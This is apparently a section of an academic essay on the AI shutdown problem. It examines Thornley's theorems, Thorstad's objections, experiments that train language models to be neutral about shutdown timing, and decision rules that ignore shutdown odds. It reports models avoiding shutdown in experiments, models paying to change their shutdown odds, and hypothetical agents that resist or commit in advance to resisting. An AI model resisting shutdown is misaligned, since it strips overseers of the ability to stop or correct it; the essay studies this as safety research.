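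### Thornley's theorems

The general result applies when a rule favours some odds of shutdown times over others. Thornley proves three theorems about why competent agents would usually have such preferences and act on them.

His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Each action changes only the probability of a press. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably choose to prevent a press. If it prefers what happens after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent has transitive preferences, thinks at least one step ahead and does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. It also assumes that shifting probability between equally good lotteries makes no difference. The two other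 conditions matter most for the rules considered here:

- **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance of X.

The second theorem concerns how fragile indifference is when preferences are complete. Thornley illustrates it with an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a short life or a long one. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of them.

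The third theorem concerns what an agent will give up to delay or hasten shutdown. It assumes that the agent is at least minimally patient, so that it sometimes accepts less now in return for more later. Suppose an agent makes 5 paperclips at the first timestep and is indifferent between shutting down then and continuing to make 3 more. If it would give up 1 paperclip now for 2 later, it prefers making 4 and then 5 to making 5 and then 3. It therefore also prefers the first option to making 5 and shutting down, so it will give up a paperclip to keep running. A similar trade in the other direction would lead it to give up a paperclip to shut down early. More patient agents will give up more, so Thornley sees a conflict between patience, which makes agents useful, and willingness to shut down.

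These theorems need stronger assumptions than the general result. The first theorem does not cover minimax regret, which violates Option Set Independence, or maximin with range normalisation, which violates Better Chances because it ranks Allow above Resist but ranks a coin toss between them above Allow. The general result covers both rules because it requires only one strict preference based on the odds and a loss too small to reverse that preference.

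Thornley uses his theorems to ask which condition a safe agent could violate. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, for instance, violates Option Set Independence. It adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function that always keeps the agent indifferent to the button. A Hurwicz agent would violate the condition in much the same way if its α varied so that short and long lives always tied. Thornley thinks the approach shows some promise, but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents still fail to be shutdownable.

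### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the use of the first theorem, though not its proof, in arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Those arguments need the claim that it is hard to design a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would lead to catastrophe. In Thornley's setting, nobody has made a request. Thorstad illustrates why this matters with his dog, which prefers to eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to, so its preference before the command does not predict what it does afterwards.

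Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing could have terrible results, so an agent that considers those results bad may now want to shut down. After a request, tampering with the button also means defying someone, so an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes is no longer indifferent to tampering, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions.

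Thornley argued that developers could not be confident of training a strong and general enough aversion to tampering. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this specific aversion only if agents were otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. He accepts that agents may not always do what people want, but thinks the claim that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe is much stronger.

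The experimental evidence he discusses is mixed. In the study by Schlatter and colleagues, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time when they had a task to finish. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to shut down.

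Thorstad's objections have force for agents that care to some extent about people, but not for the paperclip agent. That agent learns from a request to stop that shutdown is likely, but the request gives it no reason to expect fewer paperclips from a long life. Developers would want Neutrality mainly as protection against agents like this one, so the objections affect how valuable that protection is, not which decision rules provide it.

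### What trained models do

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can produce neutral behaviour. They put an agent through a series of situations that looked identical to it, and the more often it had chosen a trajectory length in that series, the less reward it got for choosing that length again. At any given length, better work earned more. The agent therefore does best by choosing a length at random and then doing the best work it can at that length.

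They fine-tuned four language models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters, using 2,048 prompts. Most prompts offered four options, combining an early or late shutdown with better or worse work. For comparison, they trained copies of each model with a conventional reward based only on the score. On new kinds of task, the models trained for randomness varied their choice between early and late shutdown but almost always chose the better work. Their average randomness was between 0.65 and 0.88, where 1 means an even split, compared with at most 0.06 for the conventional models.

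The harder test used a type of choice that the models had not seen in training. All the training prompts let a model pick its shutdown time directly, whereas 500 new prompts let it pay to change the odds. In one of them, the model has to summarise a legal case:

| Option | Shutdown after 60,000 timesteps | Shutdown after 110,000 timesteps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | Score 3, probability 65% | Score 9, probability 35% | 5.10 |
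| Write a script to change them | Score 1, probability 25% | Score 7, probability 75% | 5.50 |

The choice has the same form as Allow and Resist. Writing the script lowers the score by 2 points at each length but raises the expected score, so Neutrality requires the model to leave the odds unchanged. A follow-up test used 300 prompts in which giving up points to change the odds raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The next table shows how often each model gave up the points.

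| Model | Main test, conventional | Main test, trained for randomness | Small gain, conventional | Small gain, trained for randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training reduced the share of answers in which the models paid by 5 to 20 percentage points on the main test, and by 17 to 27 points where the gain was small. This is evidence that training a model to choose randomly between lengths also makes it somewhat less willing to pay for better odds, as Thornley's argument from POST to Neutrality predicts. But a neutral model would never pay, and all four models still paid in about two thirds or more of their answers on the main test.

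### Does a ranking across lengths remain?

The size of the gain in expected score should not matter to a neutral model, because the gain comes only from a higher chance of late shutdown, which allows better work. A model that gives something up less often when the gain is small may therefore still be ranking late shutdown above early shutdown, only less strongly than before.

Such a model could look neutral in the legal example. If late work scores 6 points more, raising the chance of a late shutdown by 40 percentage points is worth 2.4 points to a model that simply maximises its expected score. If training led a model to count only 80% of the difference between late and early scores, the better odds would be worth 1.92 points to it. It would then refuse to give up 2 points at each length for those odds, but it would give up 1. Cullen and colleagues built the follow-up test after noticing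 that the training had its largest effect where the gain was small, as we would expect if a weakened ranking remained.

Random choice is another possible explanation. If the training merely made every answer noisier, rates near 90% would fall towards 50%. But noise alone can't take them below 50%, and Qwen fell to 44.6% on the small-gain test. Granite fell to 48.3%, which is less convincing because some of its answers hit the length limit before reaching a decision. The other two models stayed well above 50%, but their rates fell further on that test than the noise estimate predicted. Cullen and colleagues also made the untrained Qwen model's answers more random, which changed its rates by at most about two points. No setting they tried made it as random as the trained version, so this check does not rule out noise.

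The first version of the study, from April 2026, reported near-maximum randomness in a single language model. Cullen and colleagues later found that the order of the options had driven part of their language-model results. They reran the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options and had the models reason before answering. In the revised tests of paying, published in October, each prompt appears equally often in both orders. A model that always picked the first option would pay exactly half the time, so that habit could not explain a rate below 50%. Most of the randomness in the choice of length also remained when the order was fixed.

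The control tests rule out a general reluctance to act. The models trained for randomness changed the odds in 95% to 100% of their answers when doing so raised the score at one length or both and lowered it at neither. They gave up score for an *earlier* shutdown in at most 2.4% of answers. The second figure is weak evidence about Neutrality, because a model that maximises its expected score will also refuse to give up score for an earlier shutdown if later work scores higher, as it does in the legal example.

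The small-gain prompts may also differ from the others in ways besides the gain. The gain is the value of the better odds minus the cost, so it can be small because the cost is high, because the odds change little, or because late work is not much better than early work. A model might be responding to any of these. Even the conventional models paid less often on the small-gain test, by 1.5 to 16 points, perhaps because a small advantage is easier to miscalculate or dismiss.

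The general result suggests a more direct test, in which developers hold the change in odds fixed and shrink the loss at each length towards zero. A neutral model would refuse any loss above zero, but a model that still ranked long lives above short ones would accept the loss once it was small enough.

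## Applying the rules to each shutdown time separately

An agent can fill its preference gaps and stay neutral if its ranking ignores how likely each length of life is. It first scores each option at each length by the utility it would expect if it lived that long, then combines the scores with a rule that doesn't use the probabilities of the lengths.

In the original example, Allow scores 1 if the life is short and 3 if it is long, or (1, 3). Resist scores (0, 2). The 10% and 90% chances no longer matter. Lengths now take the place of utility functions, so the agent can again compare the options by their lowest scores, a mix of their lowest and highest scores, or their largest shortfalls. Levi's comparison of worst outcomes, with each length treated as one case, is one such rule. All these rules choose Allow, because it scores higher at both lengths.

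### Adding the scores

Neutrality alone often leaves a choice open. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent managing a user's money has two options. Exploit adds $1 to the user's account at the first timestep and nothing at the second. Invest adds nothing at the first and $3 at the second. Either way, there is a 1% chance that someone shuts the agent down before the second payment. With early shutdown listed first, the scores are (1, 1) for Exploit and (0, 3) for Invest. Exploit is better if the agent is shut down early and Invest is better if it isn't, so Neutrality does not apply.

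Thornley's stronger condition, Neutrality+, tells the agent to add the scores. If X and Y cover the same finite set of lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σ uₗ(Yₗ),

where Xₗ is what X gives if the life has length l, and uₗ is the agent's utility function for lives of that length. Invest has a total of 3 and Exploit has 2, so the agent invests. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length before adding.

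Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. This person would still save and make plans, but would not pay for protection. The agent doesn't need this false belief, because it can know exactly how its actions affect the odds of shutdown and still give those odds no weight.

The sum makes sense only if a unit of utility in a short life is worth the same as a unit in a long one. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of any single length satisfy the standard axioms, which gives each length its own utility function but leaves the functions without a common unit. He supplies one with a condition called the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Take two lotteries of length l, Xₗ and Yₗ, and two of length m, Xₘ and Yₘ. The difference between Xₗ and Yₗ equals the difference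 between Xₘ and Yₘ exactly when the agent is indifferent between these two gambles:

- an even chance of Xₗ or Yₘ
- an even chance of Yₗ or Xₘ.

Both gambles give the same odds of each length. If the X lotteries are better, the first gamble has the better prize at length l and the second has the better prize at length m. An agent that is indifferent between the gambles therefore values the two improvements equally.

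Suppose developers want an extra dollar to count equally in short and long lives. They take two gambles, each with even odds of a short or long life. Early pays $1 only in the short life, scoring (1, 0), and Late pays $1 only in the long life, scoring (0, 1). The developers train the agent to choose randomly between them. Random choice could still reflect a preference gap, so they also train it to always choose any improved version of either gamble, such as an Early that pays $2 instead of $1. Thornley proves that, given two further conditions described below, one such pair fixes the unit for every other comparison between those lengths.

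Developers can also choose the units so that the agent acts as if each lifetime length had fixed odds. If an extra dollar in a short life counts as much as an extra 50 cents in a long one, the agent behaves as if short lives were half as likely as long ones. With infinitely many possible lengths, developers would have to choose units that make the sum converge.

### From Neutrality to the sum

Thornley derives Neutrality+ from Neutrality, the yardstick, transitivity and a weak form of Independence. This form of Independence applies to lotteries X and Y that give the same odds of each length. It requires that the agent is indifferent between X and Y if and only if it is also indifferent between them after we mix each, in the same proportions, with a third lottery Z.

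If X has the higher total and is at least as good as Y at every length, Neutrality already settles the choice. The proof for the remaining cases has four steps, which we can follow with Invest and Exploit:

1. Make Invest slightly worse and give the two lengths even odds. The new lottery, A, scores (0, 2.5). It is no better than Invest at either length and worse at one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Invest to A.
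2. Move 1.25 units from A's long life to its short life, which gives a lottery B with scores of (1.25, 1.25). The gain equals the loss and the odds are even, so by the yardstick the agent is indifferent between A and B.
3. B is better than Exploit at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers B to Exploit.
4. By transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit.

The same method works for any two lotteries with different totals. When there are more than two lengths, the agent moves utility between two of them at a time, and the weak Independence condition ensures that the rest of the lottery makes no difference. The odds don't matter at steps 1 and 3, because Neutrality holds whatever they are.

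The weak Independence condition needs a restriction on Z. The January 2026 version of Thornley's paper allows Z to be any lottery, but then the sum violates the condition. If we mix each of Early and Late half and half with a guaranteed short life worth $0, their scores become (1/3, 0) and (0, 1), and the agent goes from being indifferent to preferring Late. The proof still holds, because it only uses a Z that has no lengths in common with X and Y, or that has the same odds of each length as they do. The sum satisfies the condition in both cases.

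Neutrality+ ranks every pair of lotteries that cover the same finite set of lengths, since equal totals mean indifference. On Thornley's account, a competent agent faces only such pairs in deployment, so its preferences over its options there will be complete, even though it has no preference between a guaranteed short trajectory and a guaranteed long one. Developers create this lack of preference in training by having the agent choose between trajectories of different lengths, and it later leads the agent to ignore how likely each length is.

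### Other ways to combine the scores

We can replace the sum with each of the other rules. The table uses three of Thornley's cases, with scores for a short life and a long one. Resist* is the version of Resist in which the agent treats surviving as evidence of its power and so expects 10 paperclips in a long life. In the third case, Work earns the user $1 legally and Steal takes $2 illegally. If the agent is still running at the next timestep, it earns another $100. Stealing makes an early shutdown 99% likely, and working makes it 1% likely.

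| Rule | Exploit (1, 1) or Invest (0, 3) | Allow (1, 3) or Resist* (0, 10) | Work (1, 101) or Steal (2, 102) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Invest | Resist* | Steal |
| Minimax regret | Invest | Resist* | Steal |
| Maximin | Exploit | Allow | Steal |
| Hurwicz | Invest if α is below 2/3 | Resist* if α is below 7/8 | Steal |

Every rule selects Steal because it is better by $1 at both lengths, so Neutrality requires it. In the other two cases, developers would like the agent to invest and to allow shutdown, but no value of α achieves both. A Hurwicz agent invests only if α is below 2/3 and allows shutdown only if α is above 7/8. Changing the weights in a weighted sum doesn't help, because α acts as the weight on the short life in both cases and the sum therefore has the same two thresholds.

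With two options and two lengths, minimax regret always gives the same ranking as the sum. Resist* falls 1 short of Allow in a short life, and Allow falls 7 short of Resist* in a long one. Both rules favour Resist*, because both depend only on which shortfall is smaller. With three lengths the rules can differ. The sum favours (1, 1, 0) over (0, 0, 1.5), by 2 to 1.5, but minimax regret favours (0, 0, 1.5), because its largest shortfall is 1 instead of 1.5.

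Regret also still depends on the menu. If we add an option that scores (8, 0) to the choice between Allow and Resist*, the largest shortfalls become 7 for Allow, 8 for Resist* and 10 for the new option, so the agent switches to allowing shutdown because of an option it doesn't take. But the agent no longer gives anything up merely to change the odds.

### Ties that break Neutrality

Strictly speaking, maximin by length is not neutral. It ranks (1, 3) and (1, 2) equally because both have a lowest score of 1, but Neutrality requires the agent to choose (1, 3) every time. An agent that broke the tie at random would sometimes give up a paperclip in its long life to change the odds of shutdown. Levi's method of breaking ties fixes this. The agent compares the scores at the next-worst lengths and chooses (1, 3) because 3 is more than 2.

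The Hurwicz rule has no such problem with two lengths if α is strictly between 0 and 1, since both scores then count. With three lengths it ignores the middle score, so (0, 2, 3) ties with (0, 1, 3). Minimax regret can produce such ties when there are three or more options. With any of these rules, the agent can avoid the problem by first discarding every option that another beats under Neutrality. Applying the second rule to the remaining options doesn't bring back the cycle described earlier, provided that the rule ranks options consistently by their scores and never reverses Neutrality's ranking of a pair, though it may tie them. Minimax regret doesn't meet this condition when there are three or more lengths. Options A, B and C, which formed a cycle under three utility functions, form the same cycle if we treat the functions as lengths.

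### Levels as well as units

The yardstick compares differences in utility, so it gives utilities at different lengths a common unit but no common zero. The sum and minimax regret need only the common unit, but maximin and the Hurwicz rule need both, as they did when applied across utility functions.

Suppose we subtract 5 from every long score. Exploit then scores (1, −4) and Invest scores (0, −2), so maximin switches to Invest. Allow scores (1, −2) and Resist* scores (0, 5), so maximin also switches from Allow to Resist*. The subtraction changes the Hurwicz rule's thresholds too.

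Subtracting 5 from every long score is the same as using a utility function with a bonus of b = −5 for a long life. A utility set that satisfies POST in full contains a function for every such bonus, and maximin by length gives different answers for different functions in the set. Someone has to pick a function before the agent can act. The agent stays neutral whichever they pick, because it still ignores the odds, but the choice determines what it does in cases like Resist*. The sum avoids this because each bonus adds the same amount to every option's total, so all the functions in the set agree on the ranking.

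### What singles out the sum

Maximin with the tie-break satisfies Neutrality and transitivity, so those conditions alone can't lead to the sum. The yardstick rules maximin out. At even odds of each length, moving one unit from the short life to the long one turns (2, 0) into (1, 1). An agent that obeys the yardstick is therefore indifferent between the two, but a maximin agent prefers (1, 1).

Training the agent on Early and Late would not be enough to exclude maximin, because maximin also ties (1, 0) with (0, 1). Excluding it also requires the weak Independence condition, which extends the yardstick from that one pair to gains and losses of every size. Without this condition, an agent could be neutral and follow many other rules, such as adding the square roots of the scores when none is negative.

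Thornley says that transitivity and weak Independence seem necessary for pursuing goals competently. This is more convincing for transitivity than for weak Independence, which needs its own defence because a neutral agent already violates the full Independence condition. An agent that chooses Exploit because it secures the user $1 no matter when shutdown comes is cautious, but it isn't obviously incompetent. The practical argument for the sum is stronger. An agent that cares only about its worst length will pass up very large returns if they come late, so it would reject Invest even if Invest paid $3 million.

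### Survival as evidence

The sum's weak point in the table is Resist*, but Thornley gives four reasons to expect little trouble from cases like it:

- **Good news from allowing shutdown.** If the agent allows shutdown and people leave it running, it learns that they will let it pursue its goals. Thornley expects agents to be less sure of this than of their own power, so this news should usually matter more. In the example, the sum agent would allow shutdown if this raised Allow's long score from 3 to more than 9.
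- **Feeble resistance.** Surviving after a small effort is even better evidence of power than surviving after a large one. Thornley imagines a cheap attempt that scores (0, 11) but raises the chance of a long life only from 10% to 10.01%. Neutrality requires the agent to choose this over Resist*.
- **Better self-knowledge.** The evidence matters less as the agent becomes surer of its own power and of what people will do, while the cost of resisting remains.
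- **Higher costs.** Developers can make resistance more expensive, for example by training in even a patchy aversion to it or by promising to stop cooperating with agents that resist. In the example, the sum agent would choose Allow over Resist* if resisting cost it more than three further paperclips at each length.

The point about feeble resistance is the most useful, because it follows from Neutrality and doesn't rely on a guess about the agent's beliefs. It also shows why minimax regret needs a tie-break. When the options are Allow, Resist* and the feeble attempt, the last two both have a largest shortfall of 1, so a minimax regret agent without a tie-break might choose the more effective resistance.

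But a neutral agent doesn't avoid effective resistance either. It picks whichever attempt has the best scores, and if that attempt works, people lose control of the agent. Thornley's argument therefore depends on attempts that take few resources usually being weak or easy to notice. That is plausible when resisting means building defences, but less so for software that could copy itself with a few commands.

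Scoring by length also gives the agent a reason to commit in advance. In a case that Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent's last timestep will earn $3 or nothing. If the $3 is available, people will probably shut the agent down before it can earn the money. The agent could build a robot beforehand that resists shutdown only in the profitable case. The agent earns an average of $2 in a short life with or without the robot, but the robot raises its average in a long life from $2.50 to $3.33, because a larger share of long lives are then profitable.

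If the robot is free, Neutrality requires the agent to build it. If the robot costs $1, the scores fall to (1, 2.33), and Neutrality forbids building it. Between these prices, the sum agent builds the robot if it costs less than about 42 cents, while the maximin agent won't pay anything because any cost lowers its short score. Thornley expects such commitments to be costly, and the least costly ones to be overt enough for people to notice. He adds that if an agent could commit itself at little cost, it would mostly commit to shutting down at once unless the news was extremely good, since that would raise its average in longer lives.

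### The cost of neutrality

Ignoring the odds of shutdown makes an agent less useful whenever its user would benefit from the agent running longer. Thorstad calls this a safety tax, meaning performance given up for safety. He considers a grid in which an agent collects coins for two timesteps, or for five if it first presses a button. A conventionally trained agent presses the button and collects both coins on the grid. An agent trained to be neutral chooses randomly between the two lengths, so it often stops after two timesteps. The loss grows without limit as we add coins that the agent can reach in the longer run.

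Thorstad compares this agent to someone who won't pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept the money. Thornley's reply to the similar car windscreen case shows that the agent's reasoning isn't muddled, but the agent's choice still has a drawback, because the user may well prefer the long life.

The loss can occur even when the agent cannot pick its length directly. In Work or Steal, the user can expect about $100 from Work and $3 from Steal, but the neutral agent steals because Steal pays one dollar more at each length. If the later payment were $1 million instead of $100, the user's expected loss would be about $980,000.

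The agent also ignores odds that it can't change. Suppose the chance of an early shutdown is 99% under both Exploit and Invest. Exploit is then worth $1 to the user and Invest is worth 3 cents, but the totals are still 2 and 3, so the sum agent invests. Developers could give short lives more weight, but they would have to retrain the agent whenever the odds changed. Maximin makes the better choice here only because it always chooses Exploit. No complete ranking that is neutral and continuous can use the odds.

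Thornley accepts that neutral agents will be reckless in this way, but replies that any method short of full alignment will produce some choices that people dislike. Thornley adds that the damage is limited because the agent still lets people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it. If they teach it to dislike breaking the law, so that Steal scores (0, 100), it will choose Work under every rule. Developers therefore have to get POST right on the first attempt, but they can correct the agent's other preferences later.

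These replies work well for stealing, which people object to however long the agent runs. They do less to answer Thorstad, because retraining the agent's preferences within each length can't make it value a longer life. Developers could teach it to value pressing the button for its own sake, but that would be a preference for an action that delays shutdown, the one sort of preference Thornley's proposal has to exclude. Some of the loss therefore comes from neutrality itself, and retraining can't recover it.

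Two things limit that loss. People can keep a useful agent running themselves, so the user loses only when a longer life depends on the agent's own efforts or good behaviour. A neutral agent can also still protect itself from accidents, because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal. He describes a rubbish-collecting robot that can cross a busy road now or wait, and will receive the signal at the fifth timestep either way. Crossing gives it an even chance of 4 units of utility or none, and waiting gives it 3 for certain. Since the signal arrives at the same time even if a car destroys the robot, both options count as lives of the same length. The robot therefore compares an expected utility of 2 with 3, and waits.

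Nobody has measured how large the tax is in practice. Cullen and colleagues report that their language models scored between 0.990 and 0.998 out of 1 for usefulness after training for randomness, but this measure compares a model's work only with the best possible work for the shutdown time it chose. In one of their test prompts, the best summary of a legal case scores 3 with an early shutdown and 6 with a late one. A model that always wrote the best summary would average 6 if it always chose the late shutdown and 4.5 if it chose each equally often, but it would get full marks for usefulness either way. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected total score would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "usefulness". They don't use it because an agent that maximised it would have to prefer later shutdowns.

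Their tests suggest that learning to be neutral need not make a model worse at its work. On unseen grid tasks, agents trained for randomness did 11% or 17% better on the same measure than conventionally trained agents, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing randomly kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. They plan to test usefulness in the ordinary sense next.

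The loss will vary with the task. In the prompt that offered a script to change the odds of shutdown, refusing the script lowers the expected score by about 7%. A developer might accept that for protection against an agent that resists shutdown. The loss is harder to accept when most of a task's value comes late and the agent has to work to stay running long enough to reach it.
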